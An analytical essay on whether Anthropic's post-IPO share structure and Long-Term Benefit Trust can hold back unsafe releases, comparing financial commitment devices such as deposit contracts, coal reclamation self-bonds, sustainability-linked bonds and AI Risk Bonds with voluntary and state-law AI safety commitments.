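Anthropic filed its plans with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from profit:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
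| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Full |

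The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. The founders can therefore win every general vote without controlling the board. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that any four of the seven founders decide how to cast the Class F vote, so four people can outvote all the other stockholders combined. The founders also own ordinary shares that give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, bringing their combined share of the vote to about 61%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters.

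Founders of other companies have kept control in similar ways. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also pointed to the New York Times, where a family's special shares elect most of the board. That family also owns part of the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report republished by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies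 that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

The trust's majority is weaker than four seats out of seven suggests, because one of the four appointments needs an additional approval, by Zinner's account. The trust also lost its majority in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. It had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For about five months, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If those six had split evenly over a release, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

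### How the trust could end

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. Another critical post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reports that an earlier version of the company's charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to its terms on the trust.

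The charter that loops examined in October did not contain the failsafe. It let stockholders convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed. He concluded that the power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a Harvard Law paper that described Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Fortune called this power a "kill switch".

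At the time of the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported a different rule, under which dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights. If both reports are right, Anthropic changed the rule when it went public. Outside investors could previously end the trust if enough of them agreed, but now they need every co-founder's approval.

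Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He and NPR may be describing the same rule, although his version sounds like a lower barrier. The founders already have more than half of the general vote, so under the usual count, requiring a stockholder majority would add nothing to requiring the founders' agreement. If the count leaves out the Class F share, the founders have only their ordinary stock, about 22% of Class A, and would need votes equal to roughly another 28% of it. Employees are an obvious source of those votes, and Anthropic has given them a class of shares that votes only on a few matters, probably including ending the trust.

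On this reading, the founders must agree unanimously, and employees supply the remaining votes. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described a similar danger to NPR. In a fight over whether to hold back a model for extra tests, he said, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The founders would have to end the trust or threaten to, rather than override it on individual decisions, because their special share does not vote on the trust's directors.

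Requiring all seven founders to agree makes the trust harder to end. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. But the founders have worked together for years and would discuss the matter first, so the chance could be much closer to 80%. Even without a vote, the threat of one could lead trustees to stop insisting on a delay so that they keep their powers for the next dispute.

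Schelling's problem of renegotiation applies here too. The trust exists to protect the public from decisions that would suit the company, but the company's founders, employees and investors can abolish it. No one outside the company can prevent this, though a single founder can by holding out.

### Changing the company's purpose

Anthropic's purpose is also written into its charter. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. In its filing, Anthropic describes the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

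Delaware used to make a PBC's purpose hard to remove. When the state introduced this type of company in 2013, it required approval from 90% of the shares for an ordinary company to become a PBC, and from two-thirds for a PBC to become an ordinary company. It lowered the first figure to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished both requirements in 2020. Either change now follows the rule for other charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and a majority of the votes approves it, unless the company's charter requires more.

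Because one share carries 50.1% of the votes, Anthropic's founders would have needed only about a third of the remaining votes to remove the company's purpose under the old two-thirds rule, and they need none under the ordinary rule. But the board must still propose the amendment, and the trust elects a majority of the board. As long as the trust keeps that majority filled, its directors can block the amendment before stockholders vote on it.

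The trust therefore protects the purpose better than the voting rule does. Anthropic has also planned for what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the trust's shares. According to The Standard, the directors would in that case still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose.

Even a permanent purpose would not require the board to delay a model, because directors can say they are developing AI responsibly whether they vote to release it or to wait. Once a PBC is listed, anyone with $2 million of stock, about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, can sue over how the board balances the interests it must consider, but courts will normally defer to an informed board.

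### Choosing directors and stopping a release

Anthropic's trust works much like the inflation-averse central banker that Kenneth Rogoff proposed. The trustees cannot make money from an early release, so they should choose directors who care more about safety than investors do. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted directors with the right incentives when their decisions have consequences far beyond the company.

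Anthropic's trustees have less direct control than a central banker who sets the interest rate, because they only choose the people who supervise the company's decision-makers. They have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, and no general right to forbid a release. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also requires it to consult them on amendments and to get their approval for any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

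The trustees can stop the managers from releasing a model they think is unsafe only if they find out in time, agree among themselves, and get the board to act. That last step means persuading the directors they appointed to make the chief executive wait, or replacing them with directors who will. With hypothetical chances of 80%, 70% and 60% for the three steps, the trustees would stop the release about a third of the time. Each extra step gives the managers another chance to go ahead. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release itself, although most of the people above it serve on both of OpenAI's boards.

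The choice of directors matters more when the trust can act only through them. In October the trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. But the drug industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them, so Narasimhan's background may be more useful than it first appears.

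Unlike the trustees, the directors can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Hastings has share awards worth about $780,000 at the offer price, a small sum for a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares. Financial Express also reported a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. None of this is improper, and most listed companies want their directors to own shares. But a director who owns stock loses money when a delay lowers its price, and Anthropic wanted to keep the trustees free of that influence.

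The public also cannot go to court if the trustees neglect their duty. According to the designers, the company itself can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough. These parties are the least likely to complain that the trustees were not cautious enough, so a trust that never used its power would probably face no lawsuit.

### What Anthropic told investors

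Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 956 million shares and the founders sold about 24 million, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of $81.3 billion. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately, bringing the total to $107.3 billion and valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, including proceeds from the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

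The money from the listing makes a delay easier to afford. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026 under contracts that are nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so Anthropic would need savings to go long without sales. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and with the new money Anthropic could pay that first year's bills about three and a half times over. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, so it can survive a pause of some months much more easily than a lasting loss of customers to a rival.

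Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. This makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that a delay came as a surprise. It permits the directors to wait but does not oblige them to. The warning is also weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, because many listed companies disclose any risk their lawyers can think of.

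Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow AI development alone. It will let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to its internal work similar to an employee's, but it regards other steps as something the whole industry has to do. This position matches the reasoning in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

Investors would mind a delay to automated AI research more than any other delay Anthropic might have to consider. By Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It had also just crossed its own safety threshold for automated AI research, so a long delay at this point would hold up the work that, by its own account, its business depends on.

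### Do the founders protect the trust or threaten it?

Anthropic argues in response to its critics that its founders are part of the protection. In the filing, it called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Standard. On the day of the listing, NPR reported, the company promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. It said it would not bend to business or political pressure. After the listing, it announced a delay to its next model.

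There is a good case for founder control. An activist investor of the kind that criticised Etsy's spending could not win a seat on Anthropic's board. If NPR's account of the rule is right, a group of outside investors also could not abolish the trust to get a model released sooner. Anthropic has also kept Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, from having votes. The founders have shown they will accept financial risk, since they refused the Pentagon's terms when they expected to lose billions of dollars.

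Once most of the founders have gone and their special share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. A strong trust would be more useful now, though, while the company is making decisions that will be hard to reverse.

Founder control protects against pressure from investors, but investors did not cause Anthropic's best-known retreat. Nine months before it had any public shareholders, the company withdrew its pledge to pause, saying that rivals would carry on. The founders would feel the same pressure from rivals with or without 50.1% of the vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed to hold back the Mythos model for several months, but that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

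The founders also have money at stake. Each owns more than $20 billion of stock, so a delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each about $1 billion on paper, though people that rich may not care much about another billion. The employees are harder to predict, and they may have the deciding votes. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or far less if the total includes the founders. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, noted that many of them took the job because of the company's concern for safety, but she also expected the new wealth to raise the stakes inside the company. Whether they would side with the trustees may depend on how much of their stock they have already sold.

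The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, has criticised Anthropic in a statement called "MisAnthropic". One signatory is Oliver Hart, an economist who helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts. That theory helps explain both the trust's appeal and its weakness. When a contract gives no answer, the right to decide matters most. Anthropic gave part of that right to people who cannot profit from it, which is more than most AI companies have done, but it kept the right to take it back.

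A waiting period would make it harder to use the right to end the trust in a hurry. If a vote to end it took effect only after a year, the trustees would keep their powers during the dispute that provoked the vote. They could replace directors and delay a disputed release, and outsiders would have time to object. Founders who never intend to abolish the trust would lose nothing by agreeing to this. Publishing the full trust agreement would let outsiders check whether it already contains such a delay.

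## Money at stake: deposit contracts, reclamation bonds, sustainability-linked bonds and AI Risk Bonds

Anthropic's founders would not have to pay anyone if they abolished the company's trust. A lab could make the same kind of bet as Schelling's house buyer, who stood to lose $5,000 if he broke his word. Companies already stake money on some of their promises, and economists have run experiments on how many people will accept a forfeit and whether it changes what they do.

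### Smokers who bet on themselves

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial with 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. A local bank picked 781 of them at random and offered them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients chose how much to deposit, above a minimum of 50 pesos (about $1), and a collector visited most of them every week to take further deposits. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back. If they failed or did not take the test, the bank gave all of it to charity.

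Only 83 of the 781 people signed (11%). About 400 had told the bank's staff that they would quit within six months, and about 15% of them signed. By the end, the clients had deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes.

Of the 83, 29 passed the test and 54 lost their money. To measure the offer's effect, Giné and colleagues compared everyone who received it, including those who turned it down, with a control group. At six months, the pass rate was 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points higher in the group that received the offer, depending on how one counts smokers the bank could not test. At twelve months, the bank ran a surprise test with no deposit at stake, and the gap was still 3.4 to 5.7 points. That is an improvement of more than a third over the 9% to 15% of smokers who passed without the offer.

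The estimates are only just statistically significant, and the weekly visits may account for part of the effect. Clients who passed had deposited about 1,080 pesos on average, compared with 277 for those who failed, but this may be because people who were confident of quitting were willing to deposit more. One woman who passed told interviewers that the fear of losing her savings had kept her from accepting free cigarettes from customers at the bar where she worked. She started smoking again about a year after she signed up, when she no longer had any money at risk.

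Staking money on a commitment can work, but few people volunteer to do it, and those who expect to fail stake little. A lab has further reasons to refuse, because its investors would object and its rivals would not be bound.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977 federal law has required American coal companies to restore the land they mine and, before they start, to provide a financial guarantee large enough for the government to finish the job if they don't. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted $10.2 billion of these guarantees. About three-quarters were surety bonds, for which the mining company pays another firm to guarantee its debt, and another 12% were backed by collateral such as cash or property.

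The remaining 12% were self-bonds, for which a company that looks financially sound only has to promise to pay. A company can qualify with a good credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million, and its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its net worth.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. They left about $2 billion in self-bonds by the federal regulator's count, or $3.6 billion according to company filings cited in Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016). The regulator had acknowledged in February 2015 that Peabody and Arch might not qualify for self-bonds themselves, but they were using subsidiaries that did, which the rules allowed.

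In 2015 Wyoming ordered the coal company Alpha to replace a $411 million self-bond with a real guarantee. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. Officials could have shut its mines, but they thought the company was more likely to restore the land if it kept earning money. They let it keep mining without a valid guarantee in return for a priority claim on $61 million if it was liquidated. In *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)*, Squillace lists similar deals with all three companies in Wyoming, which together promised about 16 cents per dollar owed. He argues that such deals broke the law.

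Taxpayers may have avoided the worst losses. Alpha replaced its self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by late 2017 the government reported that the other two had replaced theirs or were expected to. But the state had backed down when the guarantee mattered. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding and noted that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

A safety policy backed only by the company's reputation is a kind of self-bond. Insolvency is a smaller worry for an AI lab than for a mining company, since a lab that breaks a promise to delay will probably be making money from its new model. Officials' reluctance to penalize a company is more relevant to AI labs, because a government that uses a lab's models or counts on its tax payments may not want to hurt it.

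Regulators also recalculate real guarantees, which is useful. In most of the states GAO asked, officials review the amount at least every two and a half years. They can ask for more as the mine grows, but they will get it only if the company can still pay. In Utah, the regulator asked one operator for another $195,000 after the operator had stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and never received the money.

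### Bonds that cost more when a company misses its target

A sustainability-linked bond is an ordinary loan from investors, except that the interest rate rises if the borrower misses a target, such as a cut in carbon emissions. Companies issue these bonds voluntarily, so the terms show what kind of penalty they will accept.

The penalty for missing the target on a sustainability-linked bond is usually small. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that the average penalty among the largest bonds was 0.25 percentage points, and that borrowers could repay about 70% of the bonds early. Most sustainability-linked bonds allow repayment to begin within six months of the target date, according to the IFC, the arm of the World Bank that invests in private companies. Bonds with larger penalties also tend to have later target dates.

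The date when investors check the target can matter more than the size of the rate increase. On a seven-year bond for €1 billion, a 0.25-point increase costs €2.5 million a year. If investors check after two years, the borrower could pay that for five years, or €12.5 million in total. If they check after six years, the borrower pays it once, and it avoids the increase if it repays the bond as soon as it sees that it will miss the target.

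Some contracts also excuse a borrower that misses its target because of a change in regulation, or let the borrower leave newly acquired businesses out of the calculation, according to the Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit cited in InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*. Others let the company adjust its targets after selling the bond, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. AI safety policies have similar escape clauses and amendment powers, and these bond contracts included them even though professional investors could read the terms.

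The investors have little reason to object, since they receive the extra interest when the company misses a target. Lefournier (2023) argues that large penalties suit neither side, and that the bonds end up costing the borrower about the same as ordinary ones. A company that accepts a tougher penalty therefore gets almost nothing in return.

The best-known test of these bonds came from Enel, an Italian energy company and their largest issuer. Enel had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023. It emitted 160 and blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The interest rate on ten of its bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* had estimated that this would cost about $27 million a year on $10.8 billion of debt. Enel had other debt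 linked to the same target, so the total cost was probably higher.

Enel paid the higher coupon without being sued, and it could not dispute that its result of 160 exceeded the target of 148. In that respect the bond worked better than any AI lab's promise so far. But Leung (2024), writing before Enel confirmed the miss, called the possible cost insignificant to its finances, and a sum of that size can hardly have influenced which power stations Enel ran during an energy crisis. When Enel announced the increase, a bond linked to the target outperformed a comparable one without the link, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

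### AI Risk Bonds

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a bond for AI developers modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Before the sale, the developer would define a trigger, a harmful outcome caused by its system. Investors would put their money into an escrow account. If the trigger occurred, the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, investors would get it back with a return that compensated them for the risk.

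The required return would put a price on the danger. In the model that Papyshev and colleagues use, investors can choose between a safe asset and the bond, and in equilibrium the two must be equally attractive:

(1 − p) × u(R) = u(r), where u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

Here p is the chance that investors give to the trigger, R is what they get back per dollar if the trigger does not happen, r is what a safe dollar returns, and a measures how much they dislike risk. If r is 1.04 and a is 1, investors who think the trigger has a 2% chance need an R of about 1.078, a return of 7.8%. At a 5% chance, they need 14.1%.

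The escrowed money earns the safe 4%, so the developer pays the difference. On a $500 million bond, that is about $19 million a year at a 2% risk and $51 million at 5%. A developer could reduce this cost by making its system safer. It could also disclose more, because investors who are less uncertain about a system usually think a very bad outcome less likely.

But the investors, not the lab, lose the $500 million. After a disaster the lab would be better off than without the bond, because the investors' money would have paid some of its victims. The lab's incentive to reduce risk comes from the yield it pays, mainly when it sells a bond and when it wants to sell another. In the example, cutting the risk from 5% to 2% saves the lab about $32 million a year, which Anthropic earned in a little over four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

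A more awkward problem is that investors would want a trigger that almost never fires, because it makes them more likely to get their money back. In Papyshev and colleagues' own model, a trigger with a 0.1% chance of firing lowers the required return to 4.2% and the developer's extra cost to less than $1 million. Yet they expect a weak or narrow trigger to cost the developer more, because auditors would rate it badly and investors would demand a higher yield. Vague wording might frighten investors, but a precise trigger that was nearly impossible to set off would suit both them and the lab. Enel's investors, by contrast, were at least indifferent to a miss.

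AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version that would keep some pressure on labs after the sale. Each lab would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose or fell with an independent index of its safety practices. The article estimates that labs would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year, so five labs paying about $10 million each a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That would pay for well under 1% of the damage from a catastrophe on the scale of Anthropic's 2023 definition. The article expects the market to grow to several billion dollars within years, perhaps helped by a legal requirement to buy cover.

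These bonds would still be useful. Victims could be paid without years of litigation, and outsiders could learn from a public price for AI risk, which they cannot do now. *AI Risk Bonds* is about harm from present-day systems, and its bonds were never meant to enforce a promise to pause, so a lab that broke such a promise without causing harm would owe nothing.

### A bond for a promise to delay

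Suppose a lab promises not to release any new model until an outside tester has signed a safety report, and wants to back the promise with money. It should use its own money, held by a trustee in government debt, because the coal cases show that a promise to pay later may be worth little. If the lab breaks the promise, the money should go to someone who cannot waive the penalty. A charity with no connection to the lab would do, as in the Philippine trial. A fund for AI safety research would be a worse choice, because the lab might have given to it anyway and would mind the loss less.

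If a lab forfeited $1 billion when it found that its own model had crossed a capability threshold, it would have a stronger motive not to find this, a motive Karnofsky already saw at Anthropic. A safer design would follow the Philippine bank, which treated a missed test as a failed one, and make the lab forfeit the money if it released any model without a signed report. Having to report on minor models too would be a nuisance, but the lab could not avoid the forfeit by arguing, as xAI did about its coding model, over what kind of model it had released.

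The tester then becomes the weak point, so the trustee should choose and pay the tester, and could use the interest on the deposit to do so. This trigger also doesn't cover anything a lab does with a model before releasing it, including the automated AI research that Anthropic's threshold applies to. A bond that covered pre-release use would need an evaluator embedded in the lab to report on it.

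Even a deposit tied to the run rate can lag behind it. Anthropic's run rate doubled about every three months between the start of 2025 and May 2026, so a deposit set at a tenth of it and topped up quarterly would have fallen to about a twentieth by the time each payment was due. Monthly payments would be better, and a missed payment should count as a breach, because otherwise the lab could let the deposit dwindle as the failing smokers did. The lab could also deposit its own shares, which rise in value with the company. A 0.5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $7.5 billion at its listing price. Like the self-bond, the shares would lose value if the release went disastrously wrong, but a lab considering a breach presumably expects the release to go well.

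### Would a court enforce it?

A court might return the forfeited money. American courts will enforce compensation that the parties fixed in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but they won't enforce a sum meant to punish. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused by the breach.

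This is a serious obstacle, because a forfeit has to match what the lab would gain in order to deter it, but courts compare the forfeit with what the other side would lose. A charity loses nothing when a lab releases a model early. Even if a court counted the danger to the public, a deposit of several billion dollars would look like a punishment next to the $100 million calculated in the earlier example for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths.

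The parties have some ways around the rule against penalties. In 1997 Delaware's supreme court upheld a $550 million fee that Bell Atlantic would have owed for abandoning its merger with another telephone company, partly because the real loss would have been so hard to estimate. The harm from an unsafe model is at least as hard to estimate, though the other company in that case had clearly lost something. English law is more permissive. Since 2015, a charge has been enforceable if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. The UK's Supreme Court used that test to uphold an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. A safety body could claim a legitimate interest in having the test done before the release.

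The lab could also draft the contract as a choice between waiting for the report and paying a fee to release early. Courts are less likely to treat the price of an option as a penalty, although they look at the substance of a contract and not just its wording. But a lab that has bought the right to release early can say that it kept its word, so releasing early damages its reputation less.

In the keeping condition, S + R + qF ≥ C, this legal doubt lowers q, the chance of enforcement. If Anthropic earns $16.8 billion a quarter, its third-quarter rate, and a six-month delay loses a fifth of the revenue, as assumed before, C is about $6.7 billion. The example also assumes that the safety gain S is worth $0.5 billion to the company and its reputation R another $1 billion. The table compares a forfeit F of $0.5 billion, as large as the whole initial market that AI Frontiers predicts, with one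 of $6.7 billion, a tenth of a year's revenue.

| Forfeit | Chance of enforcement | S + R + qF | C | Does the lab wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 90% | $1.95 billion | $6.7 billion | No |
| $0.5 billion | 50% | $1.75 billion | $6.7 billion | No |
| $6.7 billion | 90% | $7.5 billion | $6.7 billion | Yes |
| $6.7 billion | 50% | $4.9 billion | $6.7 billion | No |

The small forfeit makes almost no difference, even if the lab is certain to lose it. The large one works only if the lab thinks the chance of losing the money is above about 78%. If the lab thinks the chance is lower, it would need to deposit more, and a judge would be even more likely to see a bigger deposit as a penalty.

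Anthropic could afford the large forfeit, which would take up less than 3% of the cash it has after its listing, and the deposit would earn interest. It would be harder to get any lab to volunteer and to keep the courts from undoing the commitment afterwards. Nearly nine in ten smokers turned down a contract that put a few dollars at risk. Coal reclamation bonds avoid both problems because a statute requires companies to post them and specifies when the regulator should collect.

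## From voluntary pledges to enforceable duties: the White House commitments, the 2026 Accord and state law

Unlike coal companies, AI labs have no legal duty to back their promises with money. So until recently, a lab that broke a promise risked little except its reputation. Since January 2026, though, California has been able to fine a large lab that fails to follow its own published safety policy.

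### When reputation is enough

Reputation can enforce a promise if outsiders can see a breach, if the promise is specific enough for them to agree that it was broken, and if someone who matters to the company then withdraws business or goodwill. Suppose a breach would drive away 5% of Anthropic's revenue for six months, about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter rate. If outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing the breach and an even chance of agreeing that it is one, the company should expect to lose only about $0.5 billion. On the earlier assumptions, keeping a promise to delay for six months would cost it $6.7 billion. Even if outsiders were certain to notice the breach and agree about it, the expected loss would be only $1.7 billion, too little to make keeping the promise worthwhile unless many more customers left.

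Dario Amodei thinks that people underestimate reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own strategy, but the account is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. It explains why a lab would adopt a practice that recruits can see, but explains less well why the lab would keep it once those recruits have joined and own its shares.

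The political scientist Mark Bovens sets a stricter test for accountability. Outsiders must be able to observe what someone does, and some body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used this test and five others to compare six ways of governing AI, and rated the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest. The US medical device regulator, which can order recalls, was the strongest on accountability. These are one analyst's ratings, but the contrast is hard to dispute. Customers can impose a consequence by leaving a lab, but they cannot make it explain its conduct first.

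### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House created no way of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

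*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

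The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports. No company met all three security conditions.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither received full credit. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety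 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

For reputation, though, missing evidence is nearly as bad as a breach. If 11 companies publish nothing about how they protect their weights, customers cannot tell which ones are careful, and those companies gain nothing from their care. The pledges are also vaguely worded. Companies promised, for example, to "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams. Even with detailed criteria, two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so customers are unlikely to agree on what counts as a breach.

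The study also could not show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI may have scored 83% for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did to fulfill a commitment six months after making it.

The commitments companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies among the twenty companies. Ten came from the original sixteen, and one of those, xAI, had only a draft ready for Paris, so at most nine of the sixteen published a finished policy on time.

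IBM, Samsung and the French developer Mistral were among the companies with no policy on METR's list. They had publicly missed the deadline, but few customers had reason to care because none of the three sold the most capable models. The companies that did publish policies also committed to less than it might appear. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies, and Anthropic, whose policy was one of the eight, narrowed its conditions two months later. All twelve policies included provisions for updating them.

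### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page document calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

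Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and two auditors could reach the same verdict after examining quite different things. None of the four layers obliges a company to hold back a model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility that governments will later make those standards law.

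The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies and agreed dates with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The 2023 commitments had no such dates. Reporters can ask each company in January who its auditor is, and a company that has none will find it hard to argue that the commitment was unclear. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the auditors report to the board and the accord does not clearly require companies to publish anything.

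### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, holds labs to their own safety policies. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

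The Act lets each lab decide how strict its framework is. One advantage is that legislators don't have to decide what level of capability is too high, a question that Anthropic's staff could not settle for biological weapons. Another is that later labs can adopt stricter frameworks than earlier ones.

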